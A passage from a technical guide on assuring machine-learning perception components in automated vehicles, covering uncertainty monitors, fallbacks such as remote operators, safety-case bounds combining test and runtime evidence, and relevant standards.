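where ρ is the follower's reaction time, a is its greatest possible acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and g is 9.81 m/s². At 70 km/h, with ρ = 0.1 s, a = 2 m/s² and an invented b of 6.4 m/s², the gap is 8.0 metres for a grip of 0.8. Without an estimate, engineers have to assume the best grip the leader could have, 1.1, and the gap becomes 14.6 metres.

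Suppose the component estimates a grip of 0.80, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04. The four designs use this estimate as follows:

- An uncertainty supervisor receives a single value and the probability that it is too low. The component first adds a fixed margin, here 0.18, to give 0.98. The probability that the true grip is higher still is 3.4 in a million. If the limit is one in a million, the supervisor replaces the value with the worst case, and the gap is 14.6 metres.
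- An adaptive uncertainty supervisor changes the limit with the situation. Groß and colleagues allow ten in a million while a human driver is supervising. The supervisor then accepts 0.98, and the gap is 12.4 metres.
- A safety margin selector receives the whole distribution and picks the lowest grip that meets the limit. For one in a million this is 0.99, which gives a gap of 12.6 metres.
- An adaptive safety margin selector does the same with a limit that depends on the situation. With a supervising driver it picks 0.97, and the gap is 12.2 metres.

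Groß and colleagues simulated the designs at 60 to 80 km/h in weather from dry to freezing rain, with a driver supervising half the time. The table gives the average gap in metres.

| Design | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case grip | 14.67 | 33.35 |
| Estimate with one fixed uncertainty from design time | 13.73 | 32.41 |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 | 31.33 |
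| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 | 30.99 |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 | 29.32 |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 | 29.04 |

The best design shortened the gap by 4.3 metres with either reaction, which is 29% with the fast one and 13% with the slow one. Taking the situation into account saved only about 0.3 metres, although Groß and colleagues, whose figures these are, emphasise its benefit. Using the whole distribution instead of a single value saved about 2 metres.

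The simulation assumed that errors follow a bell curve and did not include a real grip estimator. A limit of one in a million depends on the far end of that curve, where real errors may well be more common than the curve predicts. By the rule of three, engineers would need about three million independent estimates, none of them too low, to confirm the limit with 95% confidence. The benefit also disappears if the estimator is imprecise. With an estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, no design improved on the worst case.

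Limits that depend on the situation can also be abused. Groß and colleagues quote a warning in ISO 26262 against dividing situations so finely that the required safety level falls inappropriately.

For the stop-sign component, the worst case is that a sign is present, so a supervisor could treat the junction as a stop junction whenever the uncertainty wrapper's bound is above the limit. The limit could be higher when the vehicle is moving at walking pace. A margin selector has few options when the component's output is only yes or no, but it could select the approach speed instead, choosing a lower speed when a miss is more probable.

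### The time budget

The car must be able to finish its reaction before it reaches the danger. For a stop at a junction D metres away,

v × (t₁ + t₂) + v² / 2b ≤ D,

where t₁ is the time until the alarm, t₂ is the time until the brakes respond, and b is now the car's own braking.

Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 40 metres from the junction when the camera gets its first usable image. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 32 metres, which leaves less than 0.6 seconds for the monitor to raise an alarm and the brakes to respond. Braking at 6 m/s² leaves 1.7 seconds. If the monitor needs ten images and the camera takes ten a second, the alarm comes too late for a gentle stop. At 30 km/h, a gentle stop takes only 12 metres and leaves 3.4 seconds.

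### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Use at a possible stop sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Approach at 30 km/h and take more images | Later images may be no clearer |
| Stopping | Treat the junction as a stop junction | Another vehicle may hit the car from behind |
| Simpler channel | Rely on the map | The map may lack the sign |
| Remote operator | Send the image and wait for an answer | Answers may be late or wrong |
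| Person in the car | Ask the driver to take over | The driver may not react in time |

According to Ferreira and colleagues, the most common reaction to an alarm is to switch to a simpler controller, as in the Simplex design. But a controller that can perceive a complex environment is hard to build without machine learning, so many systems brake or hand control to the driver instead. A handover can be hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

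Ferreira and colleagues also list ways to repair the answer. Software can remove haze from the image, or the system can use a backup sensor. If the model cannot distinguish between "car" and "truck", it can output "vehicle", which may be enough to avoid a collision. Each repair uses part of the time budget, and engineers have to test the repaired answers too.

A remote operator is too slow to decide whether a moving car should brake. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for operators in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4 to 7 metres in that time. The operator also needs time to look at the scene, so the car has to slow down or stop before the operator responds.

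The operator can also be wrong when the car's first reaction was right. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case from January 2026 in which a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote operator whether the bus had active signals. The operator answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, though there was no crash. Engineers should therefore measure the operators' error rate and include it in r. In a report on seven US companies that operate automated vehicles, Senator Markey's office argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when nobody is at the wheel.

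### Alarms that cause harm

Hard braking can endanger the vehicle behind. Suppose both vehicles travel at 50 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The driver behind needs a gap of about 7 metres if the vehicle in front brakes at 3 m/s², and about 25 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s².

The risk also depends on how many alarms are false. Suppose one alarm in 20 is for a sign the model missed, and one in 200 of those misses would lead to a collision. Out of 4,000 alarms, 200 are then justified, and braking prevents one collision. The other 3,800 alarms make the car brake unnecessarily. If two of these stops lead to a rear-end collision, hard braking causes more collisions than it prevents, though rear-end collisions may be less severe than side impacts at a junction. An early alarm followed by gentle braking reduces this risk.

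A stopped car can also be a hazard. The news agency AP reported that more than 100 driverless taxis halted in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 because of what police called a "system malfunction". According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, some passengers were stranded on an expressway, and there were minor collisions. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of other vehicles hitting stopped taxis from behind. Police reported no injuries. One passenger saw a message that staff should arrive within five minutes, but nobody came.

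### When many cars need help at once

A shared fallback can fail when too many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that they can proceed, and wait for the answer. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to the congestion in some cases.

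Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of them, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, appears to confuse stops with cars when it reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

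*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records some of the consequences. There were 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so taking no new passengers did not immediately clear the streets. The city considers its figures incomplete because its staff gave priority to emergency work.

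Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a failure can develop. Suppose 20 operators serve 800 cars and each request takes one minute to answer. If each car needs help once per hour of driving, about 13 requests arrive per minute and the operators can keep up. In a power cut, each car might need help after every ten minutes of driving. Once the operators are fully busy, the average response time R satisfies

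800 = 20 × (10 + R),

so R is 30 minutes. At any moment, about 600 of the 800 cars are standing still. Doubling the number of operators would reduce R to 10 minutes, but 400 cars would still be waiting.

*Advice, not control* reports that about 70 remote operators were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times for different reasons. But a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update affects many cars at once, so engineers cannot base staffing on the average number of requests. Stopped cars can also block each other. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that this happened with some robotaxis and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

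Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that cars in such a region no longer need to contact an operator at dark signals. This resembles a limit that depends on the situation. A known power cut makes it more likely that a signal is really dark rather than hidden from the camera, so requiring less confirmation is reasonable. The car still has to check whether the junction is clear, because knowing about the power cut does not show that.

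The change also covers only power cuts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A more general remedy is a fallback that needs no operator, such as pulling out of traffic and parking after a fixed wait.

New California rules address part of the problem. Companies must respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies must also direct their cars to leave a restricted emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. Neither time limit applies to a car's own request for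 help. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and exercises to test those plans.

### Leaving uncertain mammograms to radiologists

Handing over to people is easier when there is no rush and enough people are available. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of breast screening by Sarah Verboom and colleagues. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the proposed scheme, an AI model estimates the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. If the model is certain, it alone decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram.

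The researchers applied the scheme to 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women. They set the thresholds on data from half of the women and tested them on data from the other half.

| Result | Two radiologists for every examination | AI decides when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |

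The uncertainty estimate was useful because the AI model performed better when its uncertainty was low. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that the model then distinguished cancers from normal cases almost as well as two radiologists. RSNA gives its sensitivity in these cases, the share of cancers it found, as 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. However, the model classified one mammogram as normal with low uncertainty, although the radiologists had found a cancer.

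The study was retrospective, so it could not show how well radiologists would perform if they saw only the uncertain cases. Verboom calls for further research, ideally a prospective trial. It is also unclear whether the AI model needs to decide alone. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Sweden's MASAI trial, a single radiologist with AI support read about 90% of the examinations, and the workload still fell by 44.3%.

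A radiologist can read a mammogram hours or days later, whereas a car at a junction needs an answer within seconds. The scheme also limits overload, because if a new scanner made the AI model uncertain about every image, the radiologists would have to read them all, as they did before. But this works only if the clinic keeps enough radiologists. If it had reduced their number to match the lower workload, those remaining would suddenly have about 1.6 times as many examinations as they could handle.

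## Put test and runtime evidence into one safety argument

The developers of the stop-sign component now have a test result, monitors with measured detection rates, and records of where the cars drive. They still have to show an assessor that together these keep the rate of signs missed without a warning below 0.002. Kläs and colleagues reviewed published safety arguments for learned components in 2022 and found that most gave a number only for the test result and described runtime checks in words. With such an argument, an assessor may reject a system that meets the target because the monitors' detections aren't counted, or accept one that misses it because nobody adjusts for wrong labels or use outside the scope.

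### One bound for all the evidence

Four quantities go into the calculation:

- p, the share of stop signs within the scope that the model misses
- q, the share of stop signs that the car meets outside the scope
- d, the share of misses within the scope that the monitors flag
- s, the share of out-of-scope cases that the monitors flag

Of all the stop signs a car meets, a share 1 − q lies within the scope. The model misses p of these, and the monitors let 1 − d of the misses through, which gives p(1 − q)(1 − d). Outside the scope, Kläs and colleagues count every sign as missed. The monitors flag a share s of these cases, so q(1 − s) remain. The sum is

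P(missed sign without a warning) ≤ p(1 − q)(1 − d) + q(1 − s).

Without monitors, d and s are zero, and this becomes the formula for testing alone. In any realistic case, the bound rises with p and q and falls as d and s rise. Engineers therefore insert upper limits for p and q and lower limits for d and s.

With a target of 0.002 and a q of 0.0005, the test has to show that p is at most 0.0015 if there are no monitors. Kläs and colleagues then suppose that a model misses about 200 of 100,000 signs and that the monitors flag 85 of these misses. The observed detection rate is 42.5%, but with only 200 misses the lower bound at 99.99% confidence is about 0.30. The permitted value of p rises to

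(0.002 − 0.0005) / (0.9995 × 0.70) ≈ 0.0021.

A GPS check helps with the second term. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of the out-of-scope cases are drives abroad and that the check recognises 99% of those. The other half earns no credit, so s is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and p may be as high as

(0.002 − 0.0005 × 0.505) / (0.9995 × 0.70) ≈ 0.0025.

Wrong labels, by contrast, lower every figure by 0.001 if 0.1% of the labels may be wrong and each one may hide a miss. The table also gives the approximate number of misses that each limit allows in a test on 100,000 images.

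| Evidence in the argument | Limit on p | Misses allowed | Limit with 0.1% wrong labels | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and scope estimate | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| The same, plus monitors that flag misses | 0.0021 | 161 | 0.0011 | 76 |
| The same, plus the GPS check | 0.0025 | 192 | 0.0015 | 106 |

One wrong label in a thousand cancels the entire gain from the monitors and the GPS check. Developers should probably pay for a second round of labelling before they build another monitor.

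### Weak points in the calculation

The formula that Kläs and colleagues print contains 1 − q − d where it should have (1 − q)(1 − d), so it subtracts slightly too much. The difference is p × q × d, about three in ten million in this example, and none of the rounded figures change. With a perfect monitor, however, the first term of the printed formula would be negative, so Kläs and colleagues have to require that d be no greater than 1 − q, a condition the product form doesn't need.

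Combining bounds also lowers the guaranteed confidence. If the bounds on p and d each hold with 99.99% confidence, both hold together with at least 99.98% confidence. Engineers who want 99.99% for the pair can calculate each bound at 99.995%. The estimates of q and s depend partly on expert judgement. If 99.99% confidence is justified for each of them too, all four hold together with at least 99.96% confidence.

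Terrosi and colleagues found that further training can lower the detection rate d, so d has to be measured on the misses of the model that runs in the car. It also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose that a monitor flags 80% of misses in fog and 20% of the others. Fog causes 10% of misses on the road but 50% of misses in the test, because the developers added foggy images to get more misses to study. The test then gives a detection rate of 50%, while the rate on the road is 26%.

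A better model makes the monitor harder to assess because there are fewer misses to test it on. If the model misses only 20 signs in the test and the monitor flags nine, the observed rate of 45% is higher than before, but 20 cases support a d of only about 0.11 at 99.99% confidence. Developers can collect more images until they have enough misses, or accept that they can claim little measurable credit for the monitor when the model is very good.

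A safety argument that relies on several monitors needs their joint detection rate. If two monitors each have a d of 0.30, multiplying their miss rates gives a joint rate of 0.51 and, without the GPS check, a limit on p of 0.0031. But if both monitors flag the same misses, the joint rate is still 0.30 and the correct limit is 0.0021. The robot monitors that Liu and colleagues tested overlapped enough to make this a practical concern.

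The example is also flawed because its model fails even the least strict test in the table. Missing 200 of 100,000 signs gives an upper bound of 0.0026 on the miss rate at 99.99% confidence. To pass with the GPS check, the model's monitors would have to flag about 91 of the 200 misses instead of 85.

Engineers can avoid this by directly counting the misses that occurred without a warning. In the example there are 115, and the upper bound on their rate is 0.0016. Adding 0.00025 for use outside the scope gives just under 0.0019, so the same component now meets the target. The two separate bounds gave a higher figure because together they allow for unlucky samples of both the model's misses and the monitors' alarms. A direct count needs one confidence level instead of two, and it includes any overlap between monitors. It seems better for the final claim, while separate values of p and d still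 help engineers find which part needs work.

Neither method solves the problem of wrong labels. Kläs and colleagues add the label errors to p before they apply the detection rate, which implies that the monitors also flag 30% of the misses hidden by wrong labels. Nobody has measured that, since the test did not reveal those misses, and images that confuse annotators may well confuse monitors too. If the monitors flag none of the hidden misses, the last limit in the table falls from 0.0015 to about 0.0011. With the direct count, the component would meet the target only if fewer than about one label in 7,000 could be wrong.

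### The claim tree

Safety engineers often lay out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular object, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. For the stop-sign component, the bound is the main rule connecting the evidence to the claim.

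Kläs and colleagues put the numerical target in one branch of the case and the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule in another. Both are necessary because a target can be too easy to meet. A warning that often fails to appear may be better than no warning, so its target could be loose, but a loose target does not excuse developers from making cheap improvements. Careful design and analysis belong in the second branch because they make failures rarer but do not show how often the remaining faults will cause one.

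For the stop-sign component, the tree looks like this:

- The component is safe enough for use on German public streets.
  - The developers have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable.
  - The component misses fewer than two stop signs in 1,000 without a warning, with 99.99% confidence.
    - The target of 0.002 follows from the tolerable accident rate for the car.
    - The test gives an upper limit for p.
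    - Fleet records and expert judgement give an upper limit for q.
    - The monitors flag at least a share d of the misses within the scope.
    - The monitors flag at least a share s of the cases outside the scope.
    - The test images played no part in development, represent the roads, and have labels with a known error rate.

The last claim supports most of the others. Kläs and colleagues decided against arguing it only in the "reasonably practicable" branch because, in their experience, making data so good that its faults no longer matter would cost far more than is reasonable. The calculation therefore has to account for the faults. They show how to do this only for wrong labels, whose rate engineers can estimate by having several people label the same images. They leave biased and incomplete data sets, and a trial of the whole structure on a real product, for later work.

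Each monitor then needs its own claim, evidence and assumption.

| Monitor | Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty wrapper | It flags misses in conditions where the model is unreliable | Its alarms on the model's misses in the final test | Sensors measure rain, light and other quality factors correctly | A number, as part of the joint d |
| Map comparison | It flags a miss where the map shows a stop sign | The same test, with the map version that the cars use | The map is as complete at new junctions as at tested ones | A number, as part of the joint d |
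| Image-property check | It flags misses in blurred or badly exposed images | The same test | Blur and glare are as common in the test as on the road | A number for misses in the test, none for unknown conditions |
| GPS rule | It flags positions outside Germany | Tests at foreign positions, including places with poor reception | Fleet records show how much of the driving is abroad | A number, as part of s |
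| Out-of-distribution detector or SafeML | It flags images unlike the training data | Its false-alarm rate, and its results on selected unfamiliar images | Future surprises resemble the selected ones | In words only |

The last row has no number because nobody has a representative sample of all unfamiliar inputs. Kläs and colleagues still recommend such detectors as a last line of defence against problems the analysis overlooked. In the tree, they belong in the "reasonably practicable" branch. If one of them flags misses in the final test, those alarms can count towards the joint d like any others.

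The tree covers only what happens up to the warning. The safety case for the whole car also needs claims that the car reacts correctly and in time, and that false alarms do not cause more harm than the monitors prevent.

### A Bayesian network that weighs the alarms

A vehicle can also combine evidence while driving. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, connected SafeML to a Bayesian network for a simulated platoon. A neural network reads speed-limit signs for the vehicles that follow the leader. If it misreads a 30 sign as 80, a safety check that trusts the reading will treat 80 as legal.

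SafeML compares the colours in each image with those in training images of the sign that the network predicted. It calculates a Wasserstein distance and a p-value for each of the red, green and blue channels, and flags the image if any p-value is 0.01 or less. The Bayesian network combines this flag with the speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the distance measurements. It outputs a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". If "critical ML failure" is the most probable state, the vehicle falls back to a simpler cruise control.

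In the reported results, the gap and the distance sensors were always fine, so the output depended on two yes-or-no questions.

| Did SafeML flag the sign? | Was the speed within the limit the network read? | "Fully safe" | "Critical ML failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 42.5% | 4.1% |
| No | No | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.4% | 54.1% |
| Yes | No | 3.0% | 42.5% |

When SafeML flags the sign reading as unreliable, a vehicle with an apparently legal speed and a safe gap goes from "fully safe" to the fallback. This is sensible, and a network can also help distinguish a misread sign from a faulty distance sensor, which a single alarm cannot do.

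The percentages are much less useful as evidence of safety. The 54.1% is the same for every flagged sign at a legal speed, however strange the image, because the network receives only a yes or a no. The paper gives no source for the probabilities inside the network. One result looks wrong, because once SafeML has flagged a sign, driving faster than the limit raises the probability of "fully safe" from 2.4% to 3.0%. Such inconsistencies easily arise when people fill in large tables of conditional probabilities.

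The evidence about SafeML itself is also thin. The main table contains ten signs, chosen mostly because the network had misread them. SafeML flagged eight, including two that the network had read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider these false alarms harmless because the fallback is not disruptive, but vehicles that kept falling back would lose much of the benefit of platooning. For one of the two unflagged signs, the text describes the network's reading as wrong, but the table lists it as right. Ten selected cases are not enough to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so this experiment could not supply a value for d.

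A Bayesian network chooses an action for the current situation, while the bound limits how often the component fails over many situations. Developers who use such a network in the car can treat it as another monitor, run it on the final test images and count the misses it lets through.

### Subjective logic

A probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, addresses this by dividing an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If m of n observations support the claim, the usual rule gives

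belief = m / (n + 2), disbelief = (n − m) / (n + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (n + 2).

With no observations, the opinion is pure uncertainty. For a monitor that flagged 85 of 200 misses, belief that it will flag the next one is 0.42, disbelief is 0.57 and uncertainty is 0.01. An assessor who trusts the test only to a degree of 0.8 multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.8, which lowers belief to 0.34 and raises uncertainty to 0.21. Other rules combine such opinions up the claim tree, and several researchers have proposed this for safety cases.

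The advantage is that engineers can still see how much is unknown when they reach the top claim. But belief is not a cautious bound. For the monitor that flagged nine of 20 misses, belief is 0.41, almost the same as for the larger sample, whereas the lower bound at 99.99% confidence drops from 0.30 to 0.11. Engineers can calculate a proper bound from an opinion, since each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution over the unknown rate, but that is an ordinary statistical calculation. The trust of 0.8 is not based on any measurement. As with detection rates, engineers have to know whether two pieces of evidence are independent before they can choose the right rule to combine them.

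### AMLAS

Many developers prefer a structured argument in words. A widely used example is AMLAS (*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers collect evidence and fill in a template for that part of the argument. In the process that Vardal and colleagues built around AMLAS, the first round of development produces the component and its safety case, along with monitors that detect changes which would invalidate the safety case.

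This means a monitor can do more than catch individual misses. For example, a rule that detects a new camera type may never flag a missed sign, but it shows that the test result no longer applies. An argument in words can also cover questions that have no numerical answer, such as why the developers chose rain and darkness as quality factors or why they believe a map and a camera fail for different reasons.

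A safety requirement in AMLAS can include a permitted miss rate, but according to Kläs and colleagues, AMLAS lacks a way to include the effect of known weaknesses in the result. Developers check whether the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then justify and document any shortfall. A developer could therefore record that 0.1% of the labels may be wrong and explain that annotators worked carefully, without calculating their effect. The bound would show that those labels use up half of the target. The two approaches can be combined, with AMLAS providing the structure of the safety case and the bound filling in the branch about the failure rate.

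### The dispute over quantified confidence

Putting a number on confidence in the safety case itself is more controversial than counting missed signs. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined proposals for doing this in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that supporters usually offered an example with a plausible result instead of an experiment or a study of past systems. They also constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible results, and concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to approve a critical system.

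Such a calculation can mislead. Suppose that a technique averages the confidence in five claims. Four score 0.99, and the fifth scores 0 because nobody checked that the target of 0.002 was strict enough. The average is 0.79, which seems acceptable even though the missing check invalidates the whole safety argument. Developers may also be tempted by a precise total to adjust their judgements until it is high enough.

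One reply is that the bound adds up possible failures instead of averaging good impressions, and it counts missing evidence as failure. For example, an out-of-scope case that no proven monitor covers counts as a missed sign. Dong and colleagues add that learned components behave so unpredictably that a safety case has to make probabilistic claims about them. An assessor must also approve or reject the system, and one who relies on an argument in words has to weigh the same doubts without showing how much weight each one received.

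The objection still applies to some of the inputs. The values of p and d come from counts, but q still depends partly on expert judgement. Doubts about the argument as a whole are larger still. Suppose that an assessor accepts the calculation but sees a 1% chance that the test images are unrepresentative in some serious way. If the component would then miss every sign, the overall probability of a miss without a warning is

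0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.012,

six times the target. If the component would then miss one sign in 100, the result is 0.0021, barely above it. The assumption about how bad things could get matters far more than whether the statistics hold with 99.9% or 99.99% confidence.

It therefore seems best to calculate with what developers can count and to list the remaining doubts separately, each with its likely consequences and the person responsible for resolving it. Multiplying the doubts into a single score for the whole case adds little. Rueß and Burton point to a problem that neither side of the dispute can solve by recording or calculating doubts more carefully. Developers can only partly specify such a system, so a safety case can be sound in every step and still not reflect how safe the system is. They suggest a counterpart to the "reasonably practicable" rule, under which developers would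 have to become as certain as reasonably possible.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Car makers can turn to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It focuses on machine learning and describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue convincingly that there is no unreasonable risk. The scope in ISO's final draft includes evidence for the safety argument and architectural measures that control or mitigate failures. Runtime monitors are one such measure. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. ISO has listed it as due for revision since February 2026. In March 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, part 2 of a planned series of full standards, as a preliminary work item and dropped a parallel plan for another publicly available specification.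 A full standard is therefore probably years away.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, centres on the safety case. It lists topics the case has to address, including how the product detects that it has left its ODD and what it does next. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits that, if crossed, show that a claim in the case no longer holds. The standard does not set a required level of safety, so developers have to justify their own target.

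The most specific requests for runtime monitoring come from aviation. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, lists four objectives that closely match the checks in the stop-sign component.

| Objective | What the system should be able to do | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate the level of confidence in its output, from measurements or an estimate of uncertainty | Uncertainty wrapper |
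| EXP-05 | Monitor that inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution | Written ODD rules and an out-of-distribution detector |
| EXP-06 | Monitor that outputs stay within the specified performance limits | Plausibility rules |
| EXP-07 | Monitor that confidence stays within the specified level | A limit on the wrapper's bound |

Another objective, EXP-08, requires developers to record the monitoring results. EASA wants these recordings so that operators can check that they are using the system safely, developers can notice drift from the conditions they assumed, and investigators can reconstruct an accident. The objectives apply again when developers move an approved model to another airport, give it another function, retrain it with new tools or run it on new hardware.

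These objectives require a monitor of each kind but don't specify how many failures each must catch or how developers should combine several monitors. An applicant could comply with EXP-05 by installing an out-of-distribution detector that supports no number in the claim tree. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats the detector's presence as evidence of a low failure rate.

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is now turning its ideas into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds more AI techniques and operations in which no person is present,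 and accepted comments until 12 August. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described the specifications and Issue 03 as proposals.

SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe are jointly writing the planned industry standard for aircraft, which has two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. After a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow by mid-2027. The first issue will cover only models that developers train on labelled data and freeze before use.

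It will also exclude the most critical functions. Aviation grades development rigour from level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, and the draft allows learned components only at level C or below. Existing practice can assign a component a lower level if an independent channel protects the aircraft from its failures, so developers may need a reliable conventional monitor to use a learned component at all.

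The presentation contains no specific requirements for runtime monitors. It defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, and leaves ordinary software under DO-178C. A rule that compares the aircraft's position with its ODD would presumably remain under DO-178C, where engineers know how to verify it. An out-of-distribution detector that learns from data would come under the new standard, along with the model it checks.

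## Keep the argument valid in operation

The safety case for the stop-sign component describes the model, the roads and the fleet as they were when the developers collected their evidence. With the direct count, the bound on signs missed without a warning was just under 0.0019, made up of 0.0016 from the test and 0.00025 from use outside the scope. If new kinds of sign raise the second figure to 0.0005, the bound becomes 0.0021, and the unchanged component no longer meets its target of 0.002.

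The fleet's driving conditions can change too. If the operator expands from Hamburg to the Alps, the cars drive in snow more often, and the average miss rate rises even if the miss rate in snow stays the same. Retraining has a larger effect because it replaces the model that the developers tested.

An update meant to repair a fault also needs new evidence. In 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis drove past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that they would no longer prioritize keeping out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* quotes the company's view that the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". But Reuters'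 *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that violations continued, that most of the incidents came after the update, and that NHTSA is now reviewing whether it was adequate. These counts do not show whether the cars became better or worse per encounter without the number of school buses they met.

### Count results for each situation

*CUBICS*, which estimates a detector's performance separately for each situation, is designed to keep such figures current. It works in five steps:

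1. Engineers choose conditions that affect the component, such as rain and light, and give each a few possible values. Every combination, such as rain at night, is a situation, and they treat the failure rate within it as constant.
2. For each situation, they count the successes r and the failures s.
3. They turn the counts into an opinion in subjective logic, with belief r / (r + s + 2) and uncertainty 2 / (r + s + 2). The expected probability of success is belief + a × uncertainty, where a is the probability they assume before seeing any evidence, normally 0.5.
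4. When a new result arrives, they may not know for certain which situation it belongs to. They divide it among the situations according to how probable each one is.
5. They average the situations, weighting each by how often it occurs.

Suppose the model misses a sign at night, and the rain sensor gives an 80% probability of rain. The rainy situation then receives 0.8 of a failure and the dry one 0.2. With invented starting counts, the update looks like this:

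| Situation | Found | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at night, before | 46 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.940 |
| Rain at night, after | 46 | 2.8 | 0.906 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.925 |
| Dry night, before | 196 | 2 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.985 |
| Dry night, after | 196 | 2.2 | 0.979 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.984 |

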